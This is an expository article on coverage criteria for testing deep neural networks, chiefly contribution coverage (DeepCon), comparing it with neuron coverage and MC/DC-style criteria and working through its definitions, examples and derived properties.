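# Contribution coverage for neural networks and the gradient-based generation of test inputs

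## Neuron coverage and the problem it leaves

Contribution coverage measures how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercises a trained neural network, based on which connections between neurons carry a notable share of the signal. It dates from 2021 and grew out of neuron coverage, a simpler count of the neurons that a test set switches on. Both belong to a branch of software engineering that adapts program testing to deep learning. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers in this branch, the earliest from 2017. Testers use coverage to score existing test sets and to steer the generation of new inputs towards parts of the network that no earlier input has reached. Steering assumes that such inputs are more likely to expose errors, but researchers dispute this.

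### How a feed-forward network computes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through an input layer (such as the pixels of an image), one or more hidden layers, and an output layer. Each layer consists of neurons, units that each produce a single number. In a fully connected network, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Each connection has a weight, a number that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the training data. Convolutional networks, a common design for images, have fewer connections and reuse weights across the image, but the arithmetic is the same.

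To compute its output, neuron $j$ multiplies the output $o_h$ of each neuron $h$ in the previous layer by the weight $w_{h,j}$ of the connection between them. It then adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, $b_j$, and applies an activation function $\sigma$:

$$o_j = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_h w_{h,j}\, o_h\Big)$$

Hidden layers often use the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron with output zero adds nothing to the next layer. In a classifier, the output layer has one neuron per class, and the network predicts the class whose neuron has the largest output.

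The number of neurons varies widely between networks. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced neuron coverage, lists 52 neurons for LeNet-1, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and 94,059 for ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software measure coverage because a test cannot reveal a defect in code that it never runs. Statement coverage is the share of instructions that the tests execute; branch coverage is the share of outcomes they execute at if-statements and other branch points. Some safety standards set a minimum. For example, the space-software standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires 100% statement coverage at two levels of criticality (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018, *DeepGauge*). Pei and colleagues illustrate why coverage matters with a program whose bug is in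 a branch that runs for only one input value. Random tests will almost certainly miss that value, but a coverage report will list the branch as unexecuted, so the tester will know which code still needs a test.

A trained network runs the same multiplications and additions whether the picture shows a cat or a truck, so it has no branches to count. The difference between the two cases lies in the weights, which no programmer wrote. Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks and found that ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of Python code for each one. The same ten inputs pushed at most 34% of the neurons above a threshold of 0.75, and at most 1.5% in the three networks for photographs.

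Neuron coverage therefore puts neurons in the place of statements. Let $N$ be the set of neurons, $T$ the set of test inputs, $out(n, x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ a threshold that the tester chooses. Then

$$NCov(T) = \frac{|\{\,n \in N : out(n, x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}|}{|N|}$$

In the 2017 paper, this formula has "for all" instead of "for at least one". The paper's experiments use "for at least one", and so does the later journal version of *DeepXplore*. In the paper's small example, a picture of a red car raises five of a network's eight neurons above a threshold of 0, so the coverage is 5/8, or 0.625. If a picture of a face then activated two of the remaining three, the two pictures together would cover 7/8. Neurons that both pictures activate count only once.

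Raising the threshold $t$ lowers the score, so a coverage figure means little unless $t$ is given. Outputs also differ in scale from layer to layer. For networks where this mattered, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer's outputs to the range from 0 to 1 before applying a threshold of 0.75. With this method, the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three LeNet networks.

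Adding tests can never lower neuron coverage, a property testers expect of any coverage measure. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show how a measure without a threshold can lack this property. They examine a 2023 criterion that rewards variance in the neurons' outputs. Two tests that drive a neuron to +10 and −10 give a variance of 100, but adding two tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Neuron coverage also has a known maximum and gives the same result in whatever order the tests run.

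To show that active neurons reflect what a network has learned, Pei and colleagues compared pairs of MNIST images in LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons on average, and two images of different digits shared 45.9, so activation patterns do vary with the class. But the comparison covered only 200 pairs and one small network, and it does not show whether errors lie in the neurons that a test set fails to activate.

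### Finer divisions of a neuron's output

Neuron coverage makes a single cut through each neuron's range of outputs, and a test set can use it up. The test set for one of DeepXplore's malware detectors reached 100%, after which further tests cannot improve the score whatever they do. Ma and colleagues responded with a family of finer measures. They ran the training data through the network, recorded the lowest and highest output of every neuron, and divided that range into $k$ equal sections. Their $k$-multisection neuron coverage is the share of all sections, over all neurons, that at least one test input hits:

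$$KMNCov(T, k) = \frac{\text{number of sections hit, summed over all neurons}}{k \times |N|}$$

With $k$ at 10,000, the MNIST test set covered 39.7% of the sections in LeNet-4 and left most sections uncovered. Two other measures deal with outputs outside the recorded range. Neuron boundary coverage is the share of regions above and below each neuron's range that at least one test reaches, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the regions above. Top-$k$ neuron coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the $k$ most active in their layer on at least one input.

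*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests criteria of this family on transformer language models and gives a general scheme that fits them all. Each criterion divides the network into units and sets a rule for measuring how far a test set covers each unit. DeepGauge changes the rule, and some of its measures compare neurons within a layer, but its measures are still computed from neuron outputs.

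### Large outputs on weak connections

The argument for measuring coverage by neurons' outputs is that a neuron influences later neurons less as its output shrinks, and not at all when its output is zero. In *DeepCon*, Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2021) accept this for a single neuron but object to using outputs to compare neurons, because the next layer receives each output multiplied by a connection weight, and these weights differ between neurons in the same layer.

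Suppose that neuron A has an output of 0.4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to the neuron for the predicted class. Neuron B has an output of 0.2 and a connection of weight 1.3 to the same class neuron. A therefore contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and B contributes 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.26. With an output threshold of 0.25, neuron coverage counts A as activated but not B, even though B contributes more to the prediction. When outputs and weights are positive, a neuron with a larger output can still contribute less if its weight is small enough. A's output is twice B's, so A would contribute more only if its weight were above 0.65, half of B's.

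Zhou and colleagues call the product of output and weight a contribution, and their measure uses contributions as its units instead of neurons. The arithmetic behind the objection is correct, though the objection is narrower than the example may suggest. A neuron usually has many outgoing connections, so it may matter little to one class and a good deal to another. The example also does not involve an error. It follows from the definitions that neuron coverage can be wrong about which neurons mattered, but only experiments can settle whether correcting this reveals more faults.

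### Input gradients and adversarial examples

Once a tester knows which part of a network remains uncovered, the next task is to find an input that reaches it. Gradients make this practical. The gradient of a neuron's output with respect to the input is a list with one entry for each number in the input, 784 of them for an MNIST image of 28 by 28 pixels. Each entry gives the rate at which the output changes when that one number rises slightly:

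$$G = \nabla_x\, f(\theta, x) = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

A neuron's output is $y = f(\theta, x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the network's weights and biases. For a ReLU neuron with two inputs weighted 2 and −1, the gradient of $y$ with respect to $x$ is (2, −1) while the neuron's sum is positive. Raising the first input by 0.1 then raises the output by 0.2, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1. While the sum is negative, the gradient is (0, 0) and small changes to the input have no effect. For a neuron deep in a network, the chain rule combines such gradients layer by layer, back to the input.

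A test generator uses gradients as training does, but it adjusts the input and holds the weights fixed instead of the reverse. This takes far less computation than training. Pei and colleagues put the time to compute a prediction and its gradient at about 120 milliseconds per image for VGG-16, a large image classifier that can take up to seven days to train on a single graphics card.

Input gradients also lead to adversarial examples, inputs with a slight, deliberate alteration that makes the network's prediction wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too small for people to notice could alter a network's answer at will. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness mainly to the linear way in which networks add up their inputs, and derived from this a fast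 method of attack. In the usual notation it is

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $y$ is now the correct label and $J$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in $y$ falls. Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the loss. No single step is visible, but in a weighted sum the effects all push the same way, and an image has a great many pixels.

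Generators that alter pixels to raise coverage use the same tool and mostly produce the same type of input. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) regard such images as more useful for security testing than for functional testing, since cameras in ordinary use seldom produce distortions like these.

### Mispredictions, faults and labels

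A fault is a defect in the trained network that may cause many mispredictions, each a wrong answer to one input. A single misprediction may be only weak evidence of a fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a wrong answer need not indicate a bug, since no network can guarantee full accuracy.

The distinction matters for generated tests because mispredictions are easy to multiply. Pei and colleagues warn that tiny changes to one error-revealing image produce many others with the same root cause. A developer may learn less from a hundred such failures than from five unrelated ones. For this reason, *DeepGD* (2023), a method for selecting tests, rejects the misprediction rate as a measure.

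Counting faults directly is harder, because a network has no faulty line of code and is fixed by retraining. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) proposed estimating the number of faults by clustering mispredicted inputs by shared features and treating each cluster as one fault. A test set detects a fault if it contains at least one input from that cluster, and *CAFD* (2026) uses the same rule. The clusters only approximate faults, but *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) provides some support for them, since retraining on one cluster repaired its fault and left those of other clusters in place.

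Identifying even a single misprediction requires knowing the right answer. Labelling by hand is slow and costly, and a generator can produce images faster than people can judge them. The usual solution is to start from a seed, an existing input with a known label, change it slightly, and assume that the label still holds. If the network's prediction changes, the generator records an error. But if the change turns a 5 into something that people read as a 6, the new prediction may be correct.

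Riccio and Tonella checked the assumption with 220 human assessors and five generators, using only inputs that the network had labelled differently from the seed. For DeepXplore, which they adapted to test one network at a time, people judged that 92% of the valid MNIST images and 94% of the valid photographs kept the seed's label. For SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, people recognised only 77% of DeepXplore's images as digits, and 79% of those kept the seed's label, so about three fifths of the images were true errors. Across all five generators, an average of 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label. The samples were small, with 100 images per generator for each digit collection and 20 for photographs, and every seed in a collection came from a single class. Even so, they show that a misprediction rate measured without a human check can count correct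 answers as errors.

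## How contribution coverage is computed

DeepCon has one unit of coverage for every connection in the network. For each test input, the tester runs the network once, computes how much signal each connection carries, and traces the larger amounts back from the predicted class to the input layer. The coverage of a test set is the share of connections that are part of this trace for at least one input.

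Shortly before DeepCon, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) argued that a coverage criterion for neural networks must capture connection weights as well as neuron outputs, and must remain usable on large networks. Zhou and colleagues pursue the same two goals with DeepCon, which they present as the first criterion to combine outputs and weights explicitly.

### Contributions and how they are scaled

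Number the layers from 0, the input layer, to $l-1$, the output layer. On input $x$, the contribution of neuron $h$ in layer $i-1$ to neuron $j$ in layer $i$ is the output of $h$ times the weight of the connection:

$$u^i_{h,j}(x) = w^i_{h,j} \cdot o_{i-1,h}(x)$$

These products are the terms of neuron $j$'s weighted sum. The weight is fixed once training ends, but the output changes with the input, so a connection's contribution varies from test to test. A positive output on a connection with a negative weight gives a negative contribution. The bias has no contribution because it doesn't come from another neuron.

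Contributions differ in scale from one receiving neuron to the next. Those entering one neuron may run from 0 to 0.1 and those entering another from 0 to 10, so a single threshold on the raw values would pick out connections into the second neuron and miss nearly all of those into the first. Zhou and colleagues therefore rescale each contribution relative to the others that enter the same neuron on the same input. Let $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest contributions entering neuron $j$ on that input. The normalised contribution is then

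$$\tilde u^i_{h,j}(x) = \frac{u^i_{h,j}(x) - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

Contribution coverage rescales the contributions to each neuron separately, so that the largest becomes 1 and the smallest becomes 0. DeepXplore doesn't always rescale, and when it does, it rescales a whole layer at once.

This calculation excludes zero contributions because a neuron that contributes nothing has no influence on the next one. The exclusion matters when some contributions are negative. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of −0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0.5. Without the zero, the other three are normalised to 0, 0.5 and 1. If the zero were included, its normalised value would be 0.375, and a threshold of 0.25 would mark a connection that carried no signal.

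### Which contributions count as activated

The tester chooses a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A contribution counts as activated on input $x$ if its normalised value is greater than $t$ and the neuron that receives it is activated.

In the output layer, only the neuron with the largest output, the one for the predicted class, counts as activated. In any earlier layer, a neuron counts as activated if at least one of its outgoing contributions is activated. Whether a contribution is activated depends in turn on which neurons are activated, so the tester starts at the output layer and works backwards one layer at a time.

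DeepCon differs from neuron coverage in more than its unit. Neuron coverage counts a neuron as active based only on its own output. In DeepCon, a neuron with a large output can remain inactive because other neurons contribute more to every neuron it feeds, or because the neurons it feeds most strongly are themselves inactive. Zhou and colleagues argue that a neuron's importance should depend on what it contributes to the prediction, so a strong signal into a part of the network that had little effect on the prediction does not count.

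Every activated contribution therefore belongs to a chain of activated contributions ending at the predicted class. For this reason, Guo and colleagues classify DeepCon as path-wise coverage, although it counts single connections rather than whole paths. Counting paths would take far more computation, because the number of paths multiplies with every layer.

### Tracing back from the predicted class

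For one input, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and find the output neuron with the largest value.
2. Normalise the contributions entering that neuron and keep those above $t$. The neurons that sent them are now activated.
3. Move back one layer. For each activated neuron there, normalise the contributions entering it and again keep those above $t$.
4. Repeat until the trace reaches the input layer, then return all the contributions kept along the way.

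This algorithm only compares products of outputs and weights. Zhou and colleagues call it a back-propagation algorithm, but it does not compute gradients as back-propagation does in training.

They estimate that computing the contributions takes about as much computation as one prediction, since a prediction already requires all these products. Extracting the activated contributions adds computation that grows linearly. Finding the smallest and largest contribution to a neuron takes one pass, with no sorting, and the trace skips all connections into inactive neurons. They conclude from these operation counts that the method scales to large networks, but the paper gives no running times.

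Contribution coverage still has far more units than neuron coverage. By the paper's count, LeNet-1 has 619 neurons and 5,932 contributions, while VGG-19, a large image classifier, has 40,747 neurons and about 126 million contributions, or roughly 3,100 per neuron. A tester must record which contributions the test set has activated so far. Both networks are convolutional, so they reuse weights across the image, but the paper gives no separate rule for counting those weights.

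### Coverage of the network and of each layer

Let $U$ be the set of all contributions in the network, one per connection, and let $isAct(u, t, x)$ mean that contribution $u$ counts as activated on input $x$ at threshold $t$. The contribution coverage of a test set $T$ is

$$ConC(T) = \frac{|\{\,u \in U : isAct(u, t, x) \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}|}{|U|}$$

The form is the same as for neuron coverage, with contributions in place of neurons.

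Zhou and colleagues also define coverage for a single layer. If $U^i$ is the set of contributions entering layer $i$, then

$$ConC_i(T) = \frac{|\{\,u \in U^i : isAct(u, t, x) \text{ for at least one } x \in T\,\}|}{|U^i|}$$

Coverage is also computed for each layer because some layers are easier to cover than others, and a layer with many connections can dominate the total. The whole-network figure is an average of the layer figures, weighted by the number of connections in each layer, so a small, poorly covered layer near the output hardly lowers it.

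### A worked example

The paper illustrates the measure on a network with three inputs, three hidden neurons and two output neurons, which has 3 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 15 contributions. Two of the hidden neurons are A and B from the earlier comparison of outputs and contributions. The third, C, has an output of 0.3 and a connection of weight 1 to the predicted class. The output neurons, Y and Z, have outputs of 0.76 and 0.24. The trace starts at Y because its output is larger, and it ignores the three contributions to Z.

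The contributions to Y are 0.20 from A, 0.26 from B and 0.30 from C. Subtracting the smallest (0.20) and dividing by the range (0.10) normalises them to 0, 0.6 and 1. With $t$ at 0.25, the contributions from B and C count as activated. A's contribution does not, even though it is about 26% of Y's total, because $t$ is compared with the normalised contribution rather than its share of the total.

B and C are now activated, so the trace continues with the six connections from the inputs to these two neurons and skips the three into A. In the paper's count, four of the six are activated, those from inputs 2 and 3 to B and from inputs 1 and 3 to C. Coverage is therefore 4 of 9 contributions (44%) for the first set of connections, 2 of 6 (33%) for the second, and 6 of 15 (40%) for the network.

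One of the six does not survive a check. The paper's figure shows six weights for the connections into B and C. If the biases are zero, only one placement of these weights produces the stated outputs of 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C, and it gives the following values:

| Connection | Output × weight | Contribution | Normalised | Above 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to Y | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | no |
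| B to Y | 0.2 × 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.6 | yes |
| C to Y | 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 | 1 | yes |
| Input 1 to B | 0.5 × 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | no |
| Input 2 to B | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 | yes |
| Input 3 to B | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10 | 1 | yes |
| Input 1 to C | 0.5 × 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.2 | no (paper: yes) |
| Input 2 to C | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 | no |
| Input 3 to C | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.16 | 1 | yes |

The contribution from input 1 to C normalises to 0.2, which is below the threshold, so under the paper's rule the count should be 5 of 15, or 33%. This looks like a mistake in the illustration, and it does not affect the definition.

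Plain neuron coverage with an output threshold of 0.25 marks a different set of neurons:

| Neuron | Output | Activated in neuron coverage | Activated in DeepCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.5 | yes | no (paper: yes) |
| Input 2 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| Input 3 | 0.2 | no | yes |
| A | 0.4 | yes | no |
| B | 0.2 | no | yes |
| C | 0.3 | yes | yes |
| Y | 0.76 | yes | yes |
| Z | 0.24 | no | no |

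In the hidden layer, neuron coverage marks A and C, while DeepCon marks B and C. The two also differ on input 3, which has the smallest value of the three inputs but contributes the most to both B and C.

If all eight neurons count, neuron coverage is 5 of 8, or 62.5%. Zhou and colleagues point out that $t$ means something quite different in the two measures, so scores at the same $t$ are not comparable. Neuron coverage is therefore not necessarily easier to satisfy, even though 62.5% is higher than 40%.

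### Comparison with the criteria of Sun and colleagues

Before DeepCon, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) proposed four criteria defined on connected pairs of neurons in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. They adapted these from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and avionics guidance prescribes for the most critical software. In a program, a condition is a single true-or-false test, and a decision is an expression built from such tests. MC/DC requires evidence that each condition can change the decision by itself.

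Sun and colleagues give the example ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4). If a > 3 is true, b = 0 is false and c ≠ 4 is true, the decision is true. Changing only a > 3 to false makes the decision false. These two tests show the effect of the first condition, and four tests are enough for all three.

In a network, a neuron takes the role of the decision, and the neurons that feed it are its conditions. Sun and colleagues give a neuron a positive sign if its sum before ReLU is zero or more, and a negative sign otherwise. Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, counts a pair of neurons as covered if the test set contains two inputs between which

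- the condition neuron changes sign,
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign, and
- the decision neuron changes sign.

The other three criteria replace one or both of these sign changes with a change in value that the tester considers large. In a fully connected network, all four criteria have one unit per connection, as DeepCon does. But DeepCon can mark a connection as covered from a single input, based on the size of the signal the connection carries, whereas sign-sign coverage needs two inputs to show that a change in one neuron accompanies a change in another.

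Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for preferring their measure. The first is that the MC/DC criteria depend on the outputs of both neurons but ignore the weights on the decision neuron's outgoing connections. This is true of how the criteria mark a pair as covered, although the weight between the two neurons does affect the decision neuron's sum and hence its sign. The later journal version, *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), also has a variant that uses weights to choose which pairs to test, though not to determine whether a test covers them. For each decision neuron, it tests only the ten incoming connections with the largest absolute weights, because these are likely to have the most influence. Its results were broadly similar to those for all pairs.

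The other reason is scale. According to Zhou and colleagues, testing one neuron's independent effect requires freezing the outputs of all other neurons in both layers, which is hardly possible in a large network. The definition is less strict. It restricts only the other neurons in the condition neuron's layer, and their values can change as long as their signs stay the same.

An example from Sun and colleagues shows how permissive this definition is. A decision neuron has incoming weights of 2, −7 and 1. On one input, the three condition neurons output 0.4, 0 and 0, and the decision neuron's sum is 0.8. On another, they output 0, 2 and 0, and the sum is −14. The pair formed by the first condition neuron and the decision neuron counts as covered because both change sign while the other two condition neurons keep theirs.

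The contributions show that the second neuron caused the sign change. The first neuron's contribution fell from 0.8 to 0, and the second neuron's fell from 0 to −14. Without the second change, the sum would have been 0, which counts as positive, so the decision neuron would not have changed sign. The looser rule is thus easier to satisfy than Zhou and colleagues suggest, but it does not always isolate the effect of one neuron.

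Still, the concern about scale has independent support. Ren and colleagues estimate that measuring sign-sign coverage takes computation on the order of $|S| \times (|S| - 1) \times m^2$, where $|S|$ is the number of test inputs and $m$ the number of neurons. They left the criterion out of their experiments on transformer language models because it required more computation than most others. They did not analyse DeepCon, which requires less computation mainly because it handles inputs one at a time rather than in pairs. A test set of 5,000 inputs contains almost 25 million ordered pairs. The size of the network makes much less difference, since $m^2$ for VGG-19 is only about 13 times the number of contributions.

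Sun and colleagues handled networks of this size by sampling. They used gradient search to find pairs of inputs for VGG16, a close relative of VGG-19, on 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of features, where the conditions were groups of neurons. This avoids comparing every input with every other, but it leaves most of the network's connections unexamined. DeepCon can compute coverage over all of them, but it doesn't compare two inputs, so it can't directly test whether a change in one neuron alters another.

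### Networks with memory

Zhou and colleagues concede that their measure does not apply directly to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep an internal state between steps. The backward trace assumes that signals pass through each layer once, from input to output, but a neuron's output in a recurrent network also depends on earlier steps. They suggest unrolling the network into one long feed-forward computation, with a copy of the network for each step, and applying the measure to that, but they did not try it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2023) later took this approach in *RNNCon*, but changed the definition to normalise all contributions together instead of separately for each receiving neuron.

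## What follows from the definition

Some properties of contribution coverage follow from its published definitions and need no experiment. Zhou and colleagues state few of them, and the derivations below are not findings of the DeepCon paper.

### Which measure is stricter

Sun and colleagues call one coverage measure weaker than another if full coverage on the second guarantees full coverage on the first. They prove that neuron coverage is weaker than sign-sign coverage. Covering a pair requires its decision neuron to change sign between two tests, so the neuron must be active in one of them.

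Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 is also weaker than contribution coverage in a ReLU network. If a test set activates every contribution, then for any hidden neuron, at least one input activates a contribution that leaves it. That contribution is nonzero because the normalisation excludes zeros, so the neuron's output is also nonzero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the output is above 0 and neuron coverage counts the neuron. The argument holds for any threshold on contributions, as long as the threshold on neuron outputs is 0.

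Full neuron coverage does not guarantee full contribution coverage. In the worked example, a single input gives hidden neurons A, B and C outputs of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, so neuron coverage of the hidden layer is 100% at threshold 0. The same input activates only 6 of the 15 contributions at that threshold.

Contribution coverage is guaranteed to be stricter because a silent neuron's contributions never count. Zhou and colleagues also call their measure stronger, but they base this on the number of units. A neuron in a fully connected network has one contribution for each neuron in the next layer, and they multiply the strength of the measure by that number. Having more units does not in itself make a measure stricter.

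The guarantee no longer holds once the threshold on neuron outputs is above 0. For example, B's contribution to Y counts as activated at 0.25, although B's output is only 0.2. Rescaling weights can make the two measures differ widely. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 0.01 and its outgoing weights by 100 divides its output by 100 but leaves its outgoing contributions and the network's predictions unchanged. Contribution coverage also stays the same, because the neuron's incoming contributions all shrink by the same factor, which the normalisation cancels.

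If a tester does this to every hidden neuron, any output below 25 drops below 0.25. Neuron coverage of the hidden layers at that threshold could then fall from 100% to 0%, even though the network still computes the same function. Avoiding this problem is an advantage of contribution coverage, and a more general one than the example of A and B suggests.

Pei and colleagues avoid part of this problem by rescaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1. This cancels a factor common to the whole layer, but not one that differs between neurons. It also sets the lowest output in each layer to 0. In the example, B's output would become 0, so B would no longer count at threshold 0, even though DeepCon marks it as activated. The guarantee therefore holds only for raw outputs.

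The activation function tanh produces outputs between −1 and 1, and a negative output multiplied by a negative weight gives a positive contribution. DeepCon can therefore count a contribution as activated even though the neuron's output is below 0. This cannot happen with ReLU, because its outputs are never negative.

### Small and negative contributions

On every input, the smallest non-zero contribution entering a neuron normalises to 0, so it cannot count at any threshold, whatever its size. This excluded A's contribution to Y in the worked example.

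A contribution can also stop being activated while its value stays the same. Suppose A's output rises from 0.4 to 0.53, which raises its contribution to Y to 0.265. B still contributes 0.26, about 32% of the new total of 0.825, but this is now the smallest contribution, so its normalised value falls from 0.6 to 0. A's normalised value rises only to 0.125, so at a threshold of 0.25, only C has an activated contribution to Y.

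The normalisation orders contributions from most negative to most positive, so the strongest inhibitory contribution, the one that lowers the receiving neuron's sum the most, always gets 0. In a wide layer, this contribution is usually strongly negative, so losing it matters more than losing a small one, which would have little effect.

Such a contribution can decide the prediction. Suppose that two hidden neurons, P and Q, both have an output of 1 and feed the output neurons of classes Y and Z:

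| Contribution | To Y | To Z |
|---|---|---|
| From P | 0.5 | 2 |
| From Q | 0.6 | −3 |
| Sum | 1.1 | −1 |

The network predicts Y. Without Q's contribution of −3, Z would have a sum of 2 and the network would predict Z. DeepCon does not count this contribution as activated, both because Z is not the predicted class and because the contribution is the smallest one entering Z. Of the four contributions, DeepCon counts only Q's 0.6 to Y as activated.

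A connection with a negative contribution can still count as activated if another contribution is more negative. For example, if contributions of −3, −1 and 1 enter the neuron for the predicted class, they normalise to 0, 0.5 and 1. At a threshold of 0.25, the −1 and the 1 both count as activated. A covered connection has therefore not necessarily supported the prediction.

The formula also gives the exact condition for a negative contribution to count. Let $-a$ be the contribution, $-m$ the most negative contribution entering the same neuron, and $M$ the largest. The normalised value of $-a$ exceeds $t$ only if

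$$m > \frac{tM + a}{1 - t}$$

At $t = 0.75$, this becomes $m > 3M + 4a$. When $M$ is positive, the strongest inhibition must be more than three times as large as the strongest positive contribution. An active hidden ReLU neuron must still have a positive sum, so it would need a large bias or many positive contributions to outweigh that inhibition.

Zhou and colleagues notice that contributions on negative weights rarely exceed a high threshold when the neurons use ReLU, and suggest that ReLU may limit what a network can represent. The inequality offers a simpler explanation, which is that the measure's normalisation gives inhibition a low value even in a network that relies on it heavily.

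In RNNCon, the version for recurrent networks, Du and colleagues normalise all contributions together, so only the smallest contribution in the whole network is certain to get 0, rather than one contribution per neuron. Their formula does not exclude zero contributions, however. If the contributions on an input range from −1 to 1, a zero contribution normalises to 0.5. With the threshold of 0.3 in their example, a connection that carried no signal would then count as activated. Full coverage in RNNCon therefore does not guarantee that every neuron was active.

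### Contributions that no input can activate

Zhou and colleagues tested five networks, none of which reached 100% contribution coverage, and they conclude that thorough testing needs more inputs. That conclusion depends on the assumption that every contribution can be covered by some input, which the definition does not guarantee.

A hidden neuron might receive the outputs of two ReLU neurons through weights of 1 and −1. When both ReLU neurons are active, the second one's contribution is smaller and normalises to 0. When only the second is active, its contribution is both the smallest and the largest non-zero contribution, so the formula divides zero by zero. The paper gives no rule for this case.

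Counting a lone contribution as activated would seldom help here, because the receiving neuron's sum would be negative unless its bias outweighed the contribution. A ReLU neuron with a negative sum outputs 0 and cannot count as activated. The same problem arises whenever exactly one of a neuron's incoming weights is negative, however many are positive. That connection's contribution is the lowest whenever it carries a signal alongside others.

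Sign-sign coverage can detect the connection that contribution coverage misses. Suppose the first neuron outputs 1 in both tests, while the second is off in one and outputs 2 in the other. With no bias, the receiving neuron's sum changes from 1 to −1. The two tests cover the pair formed by the second neuron and the receiving neuron, because both change sign and the first neuron does not.

Positive weights do not guarantee reachability either, because the backward trace adds conditions of its own. Take two non-negative inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden neurons without biases:

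$$A = x_1 + 0.5x_2 \qquad B = 0.5x_1 + x_2$$

Neurons $A$ and $B$ feed the predicted class through equal positive weights. The contribution from $x_2$ to $A$ counts only if it is larger than the one from $x_1$, which requires $x_2 > 2x_1$. But $A$ counts as activated only if it contributes more than $B$, which requires $x_1 > x_2$. No input meets both conditions.

These examples are small. A neuron in a wide layer usually has many negative incoming weights, and only one contribution at a time can be the lowest, so unreachable contributions are probably rare at threshold 0. At that threshold, Zhou and colleagues' generator reached most of the contributions that their test inputs had missed. Higher thresholds make the problem worse, since connections with negative weights must then satisfy the inequality above. A contribution that some array of pixels can reach may still be unreachable with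 any image the network would receive in use.

For small networks, linear programming could help identify unreachable contributions, because it either finds a solution to a system of linear inequalities or shows that none exists. Sun and colleagues use it to generate tests. They take one input, note which ReLU neurons it switches on, and search only among inputs with the same on-off pattern. Within such a pattern, every contribution is a linear function of the input. Once a tester also fixes which contributions are smallest and largest, the condition for activation becomes a set of linear inequalities.

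If none of these sets has a solution, no input with that pattern activates the contribution. To show that no input of any pattern activates it, the tester would have to check every pattern, and each additional neuron can double the number of patterns. The highest attainable coverage is therefore hard to determine for large networks. If the tests score 95%, the remaining 5% may be contributions that they missed or that no input can activate.

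Neuron coverage has a similar difficulty. When Pei and colleagues measured how long DeepXplore took to reach 100% neuron coverage, they left out fully connected layers because some neurons in those layers of the image networks were very hard to activate.

### Contributions into the output layer

The trace starts only from the predicted class, so an input can cover a contribution into an output neuron only if the network assigns that input to the neuron's class. If a test set produces predictions for $k$ of the network's $K$ classes, it can cover at most $k/K$ of the contributions into a fully connected output layer.

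Under this definition, the last layer of a network with many classes is hard to cover. In VGG-19, the last layer connects 4,096 neurons to 1,000 classes, which gives 4,096,000 contributions. One image can activate at most 4,095 of them, or about 0.1%. Zhou and colleagues used 5,000 images for this network, so each class was predicted five times on average. In a LeNet network with ten classes, one image can activate almost a tenth of the last layer's contributions. Low coverage in the last layer may therefore partly reflect the number of classes.

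Such a gap may barely lower the total for the whole network. The last layer holds only 3.3% of VGG-19's contributions, so a test set that missed half of the classes would lose only about 1.6 percentage points of total coverage from that layer.

The rule uses the predicted class even when the prediction is wrong. If the network labels a photograph of a dog as a cat, the photograph covers contributions into the neuron for cats. A generator that starts from a correctly classified dog and targets one of those contributions can succeed only by changing the prediction. This affects how to interpret the generator's misprediction rate.

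The trace also leaves out the evidence for every other class. If an image scores 51% for one class and 49% for another, DeepCon traces only the first. A close decision can therefore have the same coverage as a clear one, even though a small change to the input is more likely to reverse the close one. These consequences do not apply to RNNCon, which has no rule about the predicted class.

### What the published totals count

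A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter combines all the channels of the previous layer, such as the red, green and blue values of a photograph, and produces one new channel.

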